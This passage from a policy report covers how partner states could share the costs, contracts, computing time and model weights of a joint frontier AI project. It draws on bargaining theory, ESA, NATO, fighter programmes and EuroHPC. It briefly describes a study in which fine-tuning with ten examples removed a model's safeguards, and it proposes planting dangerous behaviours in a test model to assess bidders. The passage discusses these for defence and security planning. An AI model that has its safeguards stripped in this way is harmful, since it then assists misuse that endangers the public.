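A partner won't stay for less than it could get by leaving, so its best alternative sets the minimum share it will accept. Abecassis and colleagues compare three alternatives to a partnership. A country could buy access to foreign models, which they described in November 2025 as several months behind the frontier. It could use open models, whose weights anyone can download. Or it could support national companies, but that would be expensive and the companies would still trail the leaders.

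The floor is clear enough, but economists disagree about how to divide the value above it. Suppose the model needs 10 units, so all three partners are needed, and A could instead buy a foreign model worth 0.3 to it, while B and C have no alternative. One approach gives A its 0.3 first and then splits the remaining 0.7 equally, so A gets 0.53 and the others get 0.23 each. The Shapley value gives the same split.

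Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argue against that method in *An outside option experiment*. They predict that an outside option makes no difference to the deal unless the bargainer would use it. Under an equal split, A gets a third of the value, which is more than the 0.3 the foreign model is worth to it, so B and C can ignore its threat to leave. If the foreign model were worth 0.4 to A, B and C would have to raise A's share to 0.4, but no further.

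With the option at 0.3, a fifth of the project's value depends on which theory is right. Binmore and colleagues' experiment favoured their theory. Kahn and Munighan (1993) got messier results in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*. Their data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and bargainers without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted. Many deals also wasted part of the available gain. Still, where the theory predicted larger differences between situations, behaviour tended to differ more. These models are therefore a better guide to who gains from a change than to the exact shares. Governments, unlike laboratory subjects, also have domestic voters to consider.

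### Paying for what everyone shares

So far, each partner's share has depended on the others being able to exclude that partner. But some things a project produces will benefit a country whether or not it pays. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) calls something a collective good if it is impractical to keep non-payers from enjoying it, or if serving an extra user costs little or nothing.

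"An Economic Theory of Alliances" (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) argues that large allies pay a disproportionate share of the cost of goods that benefit every member. Suppose two partners can fund safety research teams at €3 million per team, and both receive all the findings. The qth team is worth €(12 − q) million to the large partner and half as much to the small one. The large partner funds nine teams, because the ninth is worth exactly what it costs. The small partner then funds none, because a tenth team would cost €3 million and be worth only €1 million to it. The large partner therefore pays the full cost but receives two-thirds of the benefit.

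The two partners also fund too few teams. The tenth team would be worth €2 million to the large partner and €1 million to the small one, just enough to cover its €3 million cost. If they had agreed to split every team's cost two to one, both would have been willing to fund ten.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the idea on 14 members of NATO. In 1964 the United States spent 9% of its gross national product (GNP) on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across all 14, the rank correlation between a country's GNP and the percentage it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The correlation was statistically significant, but leaving out a single country can change it considerably. Recalculating from their published table gives about 0.36 without the United States and 0.73 without Portugal, which was poor but spent 7.7%.

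Under the theory, small members of an alliance have a reason to spend more when the spending also brings them private benefits. This qualification fits Portugal, whose army served a national purpose as well as the alliance because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola.

The most useful comparison for an AI project is with NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots. The allies had negotiated what percentage of any spending each would pay, and smaller economies tended to spend a larger share of their income (the correlation between national income and that share was −0.54). This supports the argument that fixed percentages stop small members from leaving the bill to large ones, but doesn't prove it, because smaller members had other reasons to pay. The facilities stood in continental Europe, brought in foreign currency and eventually became the host countries' property.

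Later research gave the theory mixed support. Economists extended the model to cover military forces that bring both shared and national benefits, and studies of later decades mostly found a weaker link between a country's size and its defence burden. By 2024, Poland and Estonia were spending a larger share of their income on defence than the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser had also allowed for this, since a country on an enemy's border may value defence more. But the theory is hard to refute because it can explain spending by size, geography or private motives.

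The argument applies less to model access than to defence. Copying weights costs almost nothing, so access has the second property of a collective good, although running the model still takes computing time. But the project can refuse to give a country the weights or can cut off its service, so a small state that wants the model has to contribute something in return. The larger partners can threaten to withhold access without endangering themselves. NATO's large members couldn't easily threaten to withhold defence, because letting an ally fall would have strengthened their enemy. Once a partner has its own copy of the weights, though, the others lose most of this leverage.

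Safety research is more like defence. If one partner finds a better way to detect dangerous behaviour and publishes it, every developer can use it. If the method prevents an accident that would have crossed borders, it also protects countries that paid nothing. A project could keep some findings secret, but that would defeat much of their purpose. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory therefore predicts that partners will underfund safety research and that the small ones will contribute least. No shared AI project has tested this prediction, and the shortfall could be smaller because of private benefits. A government might fund a safety institute to create jobs or to make its own AI services more reliable.

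NATO's pipelines are a reason for each partner to pay a fixed percentage of the cost of safety research. CERN's formula would set these percentages. It doesn't cap spending, but that would matter less for safety research than for training, because the safety research budget would probably be much smaller.

### What the calculations leave out

To calculate Shapley values for the seven founders of EFAI, somebody would have to estimate what each possible group of them could achieve without the other founders. Seven states can form 127 groups, and almost none of them will ever exist, so nearly every estimate would be a guess.

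The standard calculation also assumes that partners can transfer the gains among themselves as money. They can share revenue that way, but one government can't transfer to another the security of not depending on a foreign supplier. Shapley's method can handle this by setting exchange rates between one partner's benefits and another's. The partners would have to accept those rates, which might be no easier than agreeing on the shares.

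Outside options can change faster than a treaty can. The American order of June 2026 made buying a foreign model a much weaker alternative for allied governments. Technical progress could shift the balance the other way. If a better training method reduced the computing needed from 10 units to 8, A's Shapley share would double to two-thirds and C's would fall by half, even if neither did anything.

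The core and the Shapley value also count only gains to a group's members. Serrano notes that the basic model assumes outsiders can't affect what a group obtains, and it leaves out the group's effects on them. An AI project might take outsiders' jobs, threaten their security or sell them useful services cheaply. Olson and Zeckhauser warn that no moral conclusion follows from a purely logical model like theirs, and the same is true of the core and the Shapley value. A country with no money, chips or machines to offer adds nothing to any group, so its Shapley value is zero, even if an accident with the AI model would hurt its people as badly as anyone else's.

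## Dividing the work

Governments that join an expensive project usually want paid work for their own firms and institutes as well as use of what the project builds, because contracts bring jobs and skills that stay in the country even if the project fails. The European Space Agency (ESA), which builds satellites and rockets for 23 member states, has an unusually detailed rule for dividing work. Fighter aircraft programmes have tried several other rules, with mixed results.

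### Geographic return at the European Space Agency

ESA spends most of its budget on contracts with private firms. Under geographic return, each member state's firms should receive contracts roughly in proportion to what that state paid. JAXA's *Annex V*, a copy of the relevant treaty text on the website of Japan's space agency, defines the measure:

return coefficient = share of the value of all contracts ÷ share of all contributions.

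The ideal coefficient is 1 for every state. Suppose states X, Y and Z pay €1 billion between them, and the agency spends €900 million of it on contracts and the rest on its own staff and facilities.

| State | Contribution | Share of contributions | Contracts | Share of contracts | Return coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | €500 million | 50% | €495 million | 55% | 1.10 |
| Y | €300 million | 30% | €270 million | 30% | 1.00 |
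| Z | €200 million | 20% | €135 million | 15% | 0.75 |

ESA's Council, on which the member states sit, weights contracts by their technological interest, so a state that gets none of the skilled work can't appear well served. If Z's firms had only poured concrete, and that work were weighted at one half, Z's weighted share would fall to 8% and its coefficient to 0.41.

ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter and reviews them formally every three years. The treaty sets a minimum of 0.8, which the Council may raise but not lower. If a review finds a state's coefficient below the minimum, ESA's Director General must propose ways to raise it within a year while keeping to the normal contracting rules. If the gap persists, the Director General's next proposals must give closing it priority over those rules.

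Catching up can take a large share of new contracts, because the figures are cumulative. Suppose ESA awards another €300 million of contracts in the year after the review and the contribution shares stay the same. Z's firms would need €57 million of that (19%) to reach a coefficient of 0.8, and €105 million (35%) to reach 1. They won only 15% of the work in the first period, so they are unlikely to deserve 35% in the next.

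ESA has made such corrections. By the end of 1996 the minimum was 0.96, and Sweden and Switzerland were below it. ESA's *Resolution on the European Space Agency's industrial policy* (1997) ordered special measures for them worth 33 million ECU (the euro's predecessor). States with a surplus of more than 10 million ECU had to cover the cost in proportion to their surpluses. The ministers also decided to close the statistics that ESA had kept since 1972 and start new ones in 2000, so that old imbalances wouldn't constrain new programmes.

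### What the rule costs and what it attracts

The best-known official criticism comes from Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, in a report for the EU. According to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*, Draghi argued that the rigid allocation of contracts reduced efficiency and innovation and left Europe too slow to adapt to changes in the launch market. Critics point to the delays of Europe's Ariane 6 rocket, which are suggestive, but new rockets often run late, so the example can't show how much of the delay the rule caused. The rule's cost is hard to estimate reliably because nobody knows what the firms that never had a chance to bid would have charged.

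ESA defends the rule as a way of attracting money, because a minister can tell parliament that most of the contribution will come back as contracts. In November 2025 members pledged a record €22.3 billion, about a third more than the €16.9 billion they agreed in 2022. But the rule applied in both years, so it can't explain the increase. Science|Business' *ESA members agree €22 billion three-year budget* points to the war in Ukraine and to launcher delays that had left Europe temporarily dependent on foreign services. The rule may still explain why governments give as much as they do, but nobody can observe what they would have pledged without it.

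Newer members have another reason to support the rule. Without it, a country with a young space industry might pay for years while established French, German and Italian firms won the contracts. Even Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, a paper from the industry's trade association, describes a delicate balance between speeding up purchasing and protecting opportunities for "emerging" members.

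European Spaceflight reports that in practice every member gets a return of 0.9 to 0.95 over five years. This can't be true under the treaty's definition, because the members' shares of contracts and shares of contributions each add up to 100%, so if one state is below 1, another must be above it. The figure could be a minimum, or it could compare euros won with euros paid, in which case the agency's own costs could explain the shortfall.

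That difference would be much larger in an AI project. Suppose the partners pay €10 billion and spend half of it on chips from outside the partnership. Every partner could have a perfect coefficient of 1 while its firms received only 50 cents for each euro it paid. In Leicht's budget for a frontier project, chips and data centres take more than half the money. Geographic return would therefore probably win less political support for an AI project than for a space project, where European firms make much of the hardware.

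ESA has been loosening its geographic return rule, though it isn't clear how far. Advanced Television's *ESA introduces Fair Return structure* (2024) describes a plan to let firms that win contracts choose how to spend the money, starting with launches. Later that month, ESA's Director General, Josef Aschbacher, called geographic return a very fundamental rule. A review team proposed simpler procedures, and broader programmes in which contracts would be easier to balance. Members were due to vote on the changes in November 2025, but ESA (2026) lists no decision on geographic return among the outcomes of its October 2026 Council meeting.

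The clearest change is Fair Contribution, ESA's approach for new launch companies. Firms form whatever teams they like and compete, and governments then adjust their contributions to match the work their firms won. Under a milder version in the 1997 resolution, a state that pledged €100 million was to receive at least 80% of the work that sum would ideally bring, and its actual payment could vary between €80 million and €120 million. Adjusting contributions means the agency doesn't have to take work from a good firm to give each country its share. But a project can run short of money if the winning firms' governments won't pay more, and finance ministries dislike not knowing what they will owe.

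### What happened in fighter programmes

Giving countries work in proportion to their orders can lead a government to buy more partly to keep its factories busy, as happened with the Eurofighter. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain divided the work according to how many aircraft each planned to buy. Britain and Germany each planned to buy 250 and received about 33% of the work. After the Cold War all four cut their orders, and Germany's fell to 140 out of 580, which entitled it to only 24%. Germany didn't want to lose so much work, and in 1996 it agreed to buy 40 more aircraft, which brought its share to 29%.

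The partners also built the aircraft in ways that a single company is unlikely to have chosen. Italian factories made the left wing and Spanish factories the right, and each country had its own final assembly line. Britain later reduced its order from 232 to 160 aircraft. A partner in an AI project could likewise promise to buy large amounts of computing time, win the contract to build the data centre, and then cut its order. The partners could reduce this risk by awarding work in stages as the money arrives.

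Eight other governments bought into the development phase of the American F-35 at three levels. Britain contributed about $2 billion, Italy about $1 billion and the Netherlands about $800 million, while the other five paid less than $200 million each. The money bought influence and information but no guaranteed share of the work. Firms competed for contracts, and strong ones did well. British firms make about 15% of each aircraft by value, although Britain paid only about 10% of the planned development cost.

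Some partners complained that their firms were winning too little, and the main contractor, Lockheed Martin, gave some work to firms in partner countries without a full competition. The model also depended on the leadership of the United States, which paid most of the bill and could decide disputes or remove a partner, as it did with Turkey in 2019. A partnership of mid-sized countries would have no member with that much control.

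The Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a French, German and Spanish programme, broke down partly because the partners could not agree on who was in charge. UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners* says that in 2019 the French company Dassault was to lead work on the fighter, while Airbus was to lead on the accompanying drones and the "combat cloud", a network connecting aircraft, drones and other systems. When Spain joined, Airbus came to represent industry in two of the three countries. Dassault wanted effective control of the fighter, and Airbus objected to having less say.

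They also quarrelled over revenue and technology. Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie*, citing the German broadcaster ZDF, reports that Dassault refused to give Airbus patents or sensitive information. But Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, said in March 2026 that Airbus was breaking the original agreement, according to Space War's *France's Dassault accuses Airbus of sabotaging European aircraft project* (2026).

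Germany left the joint fighter programme in June 2026. Its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blames the companies, not the governments, but he has an obvious interest in saying so. The governments also needed different aircraft. Space Daily's *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'* (2026) quotes Chancellor Friedrich Merz as saying France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and operate from an aircraft carrier, and Germany currently didn't. The French presidency replied that the programme had included the nuclear role from the start. If so, the governments agreed to build a single aircraft without resolving a difference they already knew about.

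France is now developing its own fighter. Germany plans to decide in the first quarter of 2027 among options that include an Airbus-led project and joining the British, Italian and Japanese programme, whose members would have to agree to let it in. The dispute has also spread to the Eurodrone project, from which Trappier has accused Airbus of trying to exclude Dassault (Singsit, 2026, *Dassault Aviation confirms dispute with Airbus over Eurodrone project*).

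Cooperation on the combat cloud continues. It may have been easier to save than the fighter, which required a single design, because partners can connect different aircraft to a network once they agree on how the connections work. In an AI project, the model would need a single design, as the fighter did. But partners can cheaply adapt one model to many uses, which they can't do with an aircraft, so different national needs should cause less trouble.

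### Which AI tasks partners can divide

Work is easy to divide when each team needs little information from the others along the way and someone can check the result at the end. Some AI development tasks fit this description, and others are nearly the opposite.

| Task | How well it divides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Well, by language or subject | Common formats and quality checks |
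| Adapting models to languages | Well | Every team needs the weights or secure access to them |
| Safety research | Fairly well | Some studies need the most capable model |
| Building data centres | Well for everyday use | A large training run needs one big site |
| Supplying chips | Specialised firms already divide it | Partners can't quickly move it to new countries |
| One large training run | Badly | The chips must constantly exchange results |
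| Core research | Badly | Each result changes what the team does next |

A Slovenian institute can collect and check Slovenian text without consulting a Portuguese one every week. European countries already divide language work this way. According to Artefact, a data consultancy, eighteen states belong to ALT-EDIC, a language technology consortium. More than sixty companies and institutes support it, and it is due to receive €88 million for four projects.

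Data centres are also easy to spread around, as the EU has done. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reports 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers, and 13 smaller "antennas" that widen regional access. This network can serve many small users but can't replace one large cluster.

The EU is choosing the sites of its larger gigafactories by competition, but each bid needs the support of at least one government. Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro pentru șapte* lists five countries supporting bids for the three larger sites and five for the four smaller ones, so some countries will lose unless some of them bid jointly.

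Partners could share chip supply only by building on what their firms already do. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) describes plans by BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML for large centres to design AI chips for cars, aircraft and robots. These centres would add to Europe's skills but wouldn't manufacture chips, and a treaty can't create an advanced chip factory in time for the next model.

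Safety research is easier to divide than other core research because many of its questions can be studied separately. One team might study how to detect deception while another tests whether a model can help someone write malicious software. Much of this work can use small or openly available models. Studies of the most capable model are harder to divide because every extra copy of the weights could leak. Instead of receiving a copy, researchers could travel to a secure site or use the model remotely under supervision.

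The large training run should stay together for the technical reasons given earlier, and so should the team directing it. Its researchers run many small experiments, each of which may change the next. If the model's errors suddenly start rising during a run, someone has to decide within hours whether to return to an earlier version, while thousands of expensive chips sit idle or keep training a damaged model. A committee of national institutes would struggle to do this. A team can develop models from offices in several countries, as Google DeepMind does, but DeepMind's staff answer to one management, share the same tools and can see each other's work.

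The EU accepted this logic when it chose one winner in a competition to build a large open model. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won with a plan to cover all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). *Sovereign Compute*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that the consortium may use up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for a year, and notes the risk that the EU has no replacement if it fails. A project could reduce that risk by paying two teams for the cheaper early experiments and choosing one before the large training run.

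### A contractor, a central laboratory or an "Airbus for AI"

Partners could hire an existing AI company, as Forethought proposes. They would get a team that already works together, and they could let other firms compete to supply data centres, testing tools and language versions. But the company's home country would gain most of the skilled jobs, and the partners would depend on a firm that may have other customers and plans. Its ownership could also change. The Canadian company Cohere bought Germany's Aleph Alpha in April 2026, and aicentral says this raised doubts about Aleph Alpha's commitments to European sovereignty. A contract could require the partners' consent to a sale and give them the right to take over the code and weights if the company broke its terms.

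A change of ownership would also complicate geographic return. ESA's treaty assigns a firm to a country by its registered office, where it makes decisions and does research, and where the work will be done. The Finnish company Silo AI, which AMD bought in 2024, would be a difficult case because its researchers may still work in Finland while AMD makes the largest decisions in California.

A central laboratory would hire the core team itself and keep the team's knowledge in a jointly owned institution. EFAI has chosen this form. Its laboratory can hire the best candidates from any country if the founders don't impose national quotas. But most of the salaries would be spent near the laboratory, and starting a new institution takes time. To compensate the other countries, the partners could offer them language projects or data centres without dividing the core team.

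Some governments avoid this bargain by each paying for work at home. Nineteen EU states have designed a joint AI project under the EU's state aid rules, and eleven of them will fund direct participants, according to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană salută elaborarea primului proiect important de interes european comun*. In such projects, each government normally pays the firms in its own country. Governments then don't have to balance contracts across borders, but they also can't move their money to a better team abroad.

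The "Airbus for AI" proposal would combine joint training with national companies that adapt the model and sell services based on it. Tan and colleagues want the joint part to be a frontier laboratory owned by a group of countries, with public and private partners. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) says that Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea spend billions of public money on AI but still struggle to matter at the frontier. It argues that most of the money goes to small start-ups or large industrial alliances, and too little to shared capacity. Developers of open models also face rising training costs and uneven access to computing.

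The paper also calls for open infrastructure and democratic control, and describes AI as a potential public good. Public AI says it is helping partners plan the first steps.

Training the model jointly and adapting it nationally suits the technology well, because training loses the most from being split up. National companies can do the adaptation separately, and it benefits from their local knowledge. Companies that depend on selling services also have an incentive, often missing in research consortia, to demand a usable model.

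The original Airbus is a mixed precedent for dividing work between countries. For its first three decades it was a consortium whose owners were also its suppliers. British factories specialised in wings, German ones in much of the fuselage, and French ones in the cockpit and final assembly. The British government withdrew in 1969, but Hawker Siddeley, a British company, kept making the wings because it was good at it. The arrangement produced successful aircraft, but the owners had little reason to tell each other what their parts really cost. They merged most of the business into one company in 2001.

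Even then, the old divisions caused trouble. German and French engineers used different versions of design software for the A380, and in 2006 workers found that the wiring didn't fit. This contributed to a delay of about two years. Airbus survived the delay, but a frontier model released two years late would probably be obsolete.

It is harder to decide whether the joint company should publish its model's weights. If it does, firms in countries that paid nothing can adapt the model too, and the partners can't withdraw it if they later discover a dangerous ability. If it keeps the weights secret, national companies must work through a controlled service or accept strict security, and the project becomes less of a public good. The partners could publish older or less capable models and restrict the newest, but national companies would then argue about who gets the newest one first.

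### Why testing and security should stay outside the quota

Awarding work by nationality does the most harm when poor work is hard to notice. A faulty cooling system will show up in an inspection or when the chips overheat. But if a weak testing team misses a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, its report will look the same as a strong team's report on a harmless model, and the partners may not discover the mistake until after the model is released.

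State Z in the earlier example needed another €9 million of the existing €900 million in contracts to reach the 0.8 minimum. If the project had a €9 million safety-testing contract left to award, giving it to Z's firm would close that gap exactly, even if a firm in X had much better testers. Under ESA's second correction step, the official in charge might have to propose that award. Security contracts carry the same risk.

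An AI project could leave testing and security out of the calculation of returns at little cost to the partners. If testing and security made up 5% of contracts and Z's firms won none of those contracts, Z would need 16.8% of the remaining work, instead of 16% of all the work, to receive the same amount of money.

The project could then choose testers by giving bidders a trial. Its staff would plant known dangerous behaviours in a small model, ask each bidder to find them, and count the discoveries and false alarms. Bidders shouldn't help design the trial, and the planted behaviours should change each time. A trial can't show who will find dangers nobody has thought of, so the project might hire two good teams with different methods. Nationality could still matter where it helps a team do the work, for example in testing whether a model gives dangerous instructions in Polish.

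For ordinary work, firms would compete for each contract, and the partners would balance each country's share only across the whole programme and over several years. CERN's purchasing rules offer a mild way to do this. When a large supply contract would otherwise go to a firm from a country that already has plenty of work, a bidder from a country that has received too little can win by matching the lowest price, if its original bid was within 20% of that price. CERN still gets the lowest price, and both bidders must meet the technical requirements, but firms may offer less competitive prices if they expect a rival to match them.

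Some partners would still win too little work. They could pay less, as under Fair Contribution, or receive help to train engineers and prepare better bids. A rich country with strong AI firms would probably prefer to let them pay less, because helping them would create competitors. A poorer partner might insist on the help, since paying less would leave it as dependent on foreign expertise as before.

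## Dividing access to computing time, models and weights

Contracts and research posts benefit a partner's firms and institutes, but a government that joined to depend less on foreign AI will care more about what it can use. Access rights might range from a few hours on the project's chips to everything a partner would need to rebuild the model.

### Five levels of access

| Level | What the partner gains | What it could do without the others' consent | What leaks if its security fails |
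|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Chips for its own research and models | Run anything the operator's checks miss | Its own data and models |
| Use through a controlled service | The model's answers | Misuse the answers, or collect them to train an imitation, until the operator notices | Its account, questions and documents |
| Right to adapt | A model suited to its language, laws or agencies | Weaken the model's safeguards, perhaps by accident | Its training examples and access to the altered model |
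| Copy of the weights | Independence from the project's servers | Run, alter or pass on the model | The whole model, permanently |
| Training methods | The ability to build later models | Start or help a rival project | Knowledge that improves a thief's future models |

In a controlled service, the weights stay on the project's machines. A ministry sends requests over the network and gets answers, while the operator can record requests, refuse some and close accounts. This protects the model better than it protects the ministry, because the operator may be able to read the ministry's questions.

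A partner can also adapt a model without holding the weights. It sends training examples to the operator, which does the extra training and hosts the result. But keeping the weights in one place doesn't keep the adapted model safe. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's adaptation service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nearly any harmful request, using ten examples at a cost of less than 20 cents. They also found that harmless examples could weaken the safeguards somewhat, so the project would have to test every adapted model again.

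Whether the weights or the training methods are more valuable depends on who gets them. A small country with a modest data centre could use the weights the same day, but could do little with the methods because it lacks the chips for a large training run. A rival with huge clusters would probably prefer the methods, because they could improve all its later models, while the weights would give it only one model that will soon be out of date. Methods are also harder to contain, since researchers who change jobs still remember them.

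### How EuroHPC divides supercomputer time

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys the EU's shared supercomputers, ties computing time to payment. Its 2021 regulation covers three types of supercomputer, and *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* added AI gigafactories.

| Machine | Most the EU pays | EU's maximum share of time | Who pays the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end supercomputer | 50% of purchase and running costs | 50% | Host state or group of states |
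| Mid-range supercomputer | 35% of purchase and running costs | 35% | Host state or group of states |
| Industrial supercomputer | 35% of purchase cost | 35% | Private partners |
| AI gigafactory | 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure | 17% | At least as much from states, the remainder from the operating consortium |

When several states host a high-end or mid-range machine together, they agree on how to divide their share of the computing time. For LUMI-AI, where the EU pays half the cost, Finland and its five partners can therefore choose how to divide the other half of the time.

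For the EU's part, researchers instead apply for time and experts judge the proposals, so a good team can get hours even if its country hosts no machine. Public bodies use this time for free, as do small companies for some innovation work. Commercial users pay market prices and can have at most 20% of the EU's time, which on a high-end machine is 10% of all hours. The governing board monitors how much time each country's users get and can adjust the allocation.

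The rule for gigafactories is more generous to governments because it divides computing time according to capital spending alone. Suppose the computing infrastructure costs €3 billion and running it for five years costs another €1 billion. The EU would pay €510 million, about 13% of the total, and receive 17% of the hours. The operating consortium would pay all the running costs. But if the states also paid 17% of the capital cost, the companies would still control 66% of the time, making it hard to reserve the site for a public training run.

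The rules also let states donate computing time to the EU, mainly for start-ups and small firms, or for projects that build open frontier models. The Council of the European Union doesn't count this time as an in-kind contribution, which avoids arguments over its price but removes a reason to donate. EFAI's founders are considering a pool of public computing time. If they create one, EFAI would have to decide whether to credit members for the hours they supply.

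### The Space Station's percentages and trades

The International Space Station divides research use separately for each laboratory. Under agreements from 1998, Europe and Japan each keep 51% of the research use of the laboratory they supplied, while the United States gets 46.7% and Canada 2.3%. The United States keeps 97.7% of the use of its own laboratory, and Canada gets the other 2.3%. Russia keeps full use of its own modules and is not part of this division.

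Four partners in the International Space Station divide the use of their laboratories, as well as resources such as electricity and astronauts' working time. The United States gets 76.6% of these resources, Japan 12.8%, Europe 8.3% and Canada 2.3%. Canada has no laboratory on the station and earned its share by supplying robotic equipment, including the arm that helped assemble the station. The United States earned its large share of the European and Japanese laboratories by supplying most of what keeps them working, such as power and cooling.

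These percentages also set each partner's share of the common operating costs, but partners often pay with services instead of cash. Europe flew five cargo ships to the station between 2008 and 2014, and later covered part of its bill by building the propulsion and supply module for NASA's Orion spacecraft. It also built two connecting modules for NASA in exchange for the launch of its laboratory. Partners may also trade or sell their research time.

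This arrangement could help an AI project whose members contribute very different things. A country that supplied electricity or a site could receive a fixed percentage of the computing time, as Canada did on the International Space Station for its robotics. A partner with more computing time than its researchers need could trade some of it for help adapting the model to its language. Governments could also spend most of their money at home.

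But the station's partners could fix percentages for decades because its laboratories stay in use that long. AI chips last four years on average, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a plan for a European AI institution. If the percentages never changed, a government that paid for the first cluster could keep its share after others had paid to replace every chip in it. The shares would therefore need regular revision, like the credits for computing time.

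### When national use and joint training collide

Suppose the partners build one cluster of 50,000 chips, which provides 438 million chip-hours a year. A partner that supplied 10% of the computing receives 10% of the hours, or 43.8 million. It could use 5,000 chips all year or the whole cluster for 36.5 days. Running 5,000 chips all year gives it little that it couldn't have had at home, so the advantage of joining is being able to use all 50,000 at once.

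But if every partner gets back all the hours it supplied, no time remains for the joint model. If each instead gives 30% of its hours to that model, the partner that supplied 10% of the total would keep 30.7 million hours, enough to run 3,500 chips continuously for a year.

Training the project's model as planned, on 40,000 chips for 90 days, takes 86.4 million chip-hours, well below the 131 million that the partners set aside. But if the partners spread their own hours evenly through the year, they occupy 35,000 chips at all times and leave only 15,000 for training. The run then takes 240 days instead of 90, which delays the model by five months.

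The partners could instead cut back their national use during the run, leaving 10,000 chips to share. The partner with 10% would then have 1,000 chips instead of 3,500. After the run, it could use about 4,300 chips for the rest of the year, so it would still receive all the hours it was promised. A university could probably plan its experiments around this, but a hospital service could not plan around losing more than two-thirds of its computing for three months.

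Partners could prevent much of this conflict by separating guaranteed hours from flexible ones. In the example, they could guarantee at most 10,000 chips in total for services that must never stop, and let the project move all other work to make room for training. A guaranteed hour should use up more of a partner's allowance than a flexible one, or every ministry would call its work essential. Partners could also run everyday services on smaller national machines.

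The EU will face a similar problem in its gigafactories. Its rules reserve computing time for EU-funded research projects and give them priority in scheduling. This helps researchers who have waited months for a slot, but each guarantee makes it harder to free the whole machine for a very large run.

### The Centre for Future Generations' "CERN for AI"

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would divide access partly by security level. In its 2024 report, published under its former name, the International Center for Future Generations, it estimated that the institution would cost €31.5 billion over three years. About €13 billion would buy 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips. The rest would pay for buildings and cooling (€6.5 billion), networks (€5 billion), a staff of 3,000 (€4.5 billion), energy (€1.5 billion) and other operations (€1 billion).

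The plan aimed to match the leading companies by 2026, but their spending has outgrown it. Its data centres would have had 470 megawatts of computing equipment, less than half the 1.1 gigawatts reported for New Carlisle alone. The budget wouldn't pay for replacing the first generation of chips. Most of the initial funding would come from the EU, national governments and companies. Later, the institution could earn money by licensing models and renting out spare computing capacity.

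Its legal form would be a joint undertaking, like EuroHPC. A comparison of six existing institutions, commissioned by the centre, favoured this form because it can combine public and private money, pay competitive salaries and admit some non-EU countries. EuroHPC began work only ten months after it was proposed. But it has struggled to hire specialists, and the centre blames unclear governance rules for some of EuroHPC's administrative problems. The new institution would therefore need different rules on staffing and management.

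Inside the institution, the leadership would give computing time to research programmes, not to countries. No government would have hours of its own to protect, so national use wouldn't conflict with joint training. But a finance minister couldn't point to a guaranteed amount of computing time in return for the country's money. At least a quarter of the computing and staff spending would go to basic research on making AI reliable and understandable.

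Members would instead gain access to two tiers of work.

| | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Open research, applications and models that users reach through the cloud | Models that pass a danger threshold, a unit that assesses AI risks, and some defensive technology |
| Security level | 1–2 | 3–4 |
| Who has access | Full and partial members, and partner companies | Full members that meet strict cybersecurity rules |

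Full members would have votes and pay substantially more than partial members. The centre would start with EU and neighbouring states, and its founders would include Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The proposal also suggests conditions on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. A member that shared technology without permission could lose its votes, its access to sensitive work or eventually its membership.

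The security levels come from RAND, an American research organisation, and run from 1 to 5. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders with budgets of about $1 million. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers, who might spend $10 million on an attack. The International Center for Future Generations expects attacks of both kinds on a multi-billion-euro project, so its immediate requirement of level 3 for protecting the weights is too low by its own reasoning. It does recommend level 4 for vetting staff and says the upper tier may eventually need level 5.

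The institution would also change how it distributes models as they become more dangerous. At first it would publish the weights. If that became too risky, it would license them to qualified companies in return for research funding. For models with extreme security risks, it would keep the weights and sell access through its own service. In the full blueprint, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) leave major decisions like these to representatives of the member governments, advised by independent experts.

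The licensing stage looks like the weakest part of the plan. It would apply to models that are too dangerous to publish, but every licensed company would hold another copy of the weights. If a model could seriously help someone attack a power grid, the project should probably skip licensing and offer it only through a controlled service. The plan also has a financial problem, because few companies will pay to license the institution's models while it gives the weights away.

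The members would share the benefits through a shareholder system that helps smaller countries but still rewards larger investments. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, add that participating countries and companies would receive dividends from commercial models and have access to research and data sets. Neither they nor the blueprint give a formula, so the question of how far to favour smaller countries remains open.

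### Equal or graded access

Governments that pay most of the costs will want access in proportion to their contributions. If all partners received equal access, each could pay only the minimum, and the project might never raise enough money. Voters in the largest contributing country would also find it hard to accept that a partner paying 1% of the costs received as many chip-hours as their own country.

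Small countries can reply that sharing a finished model takes nothing away from the larger partners. If Estonia receives only a weaker version, it may buy the best American model instead, and the project would lose both its contribution and a customer. Equal access to the model would also reduce arguments over what each partner's contribution is worth.

These arguments concern different things. Computing time runs out, so partners have good reason to divide it by contribution. A model doesn't, so every partner could use the same version from the same day and pay for its own running costs. The partners could also soften the division of computing time by sharing part of it equally:

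share of hours = e ÷ n + (1 − e) × c

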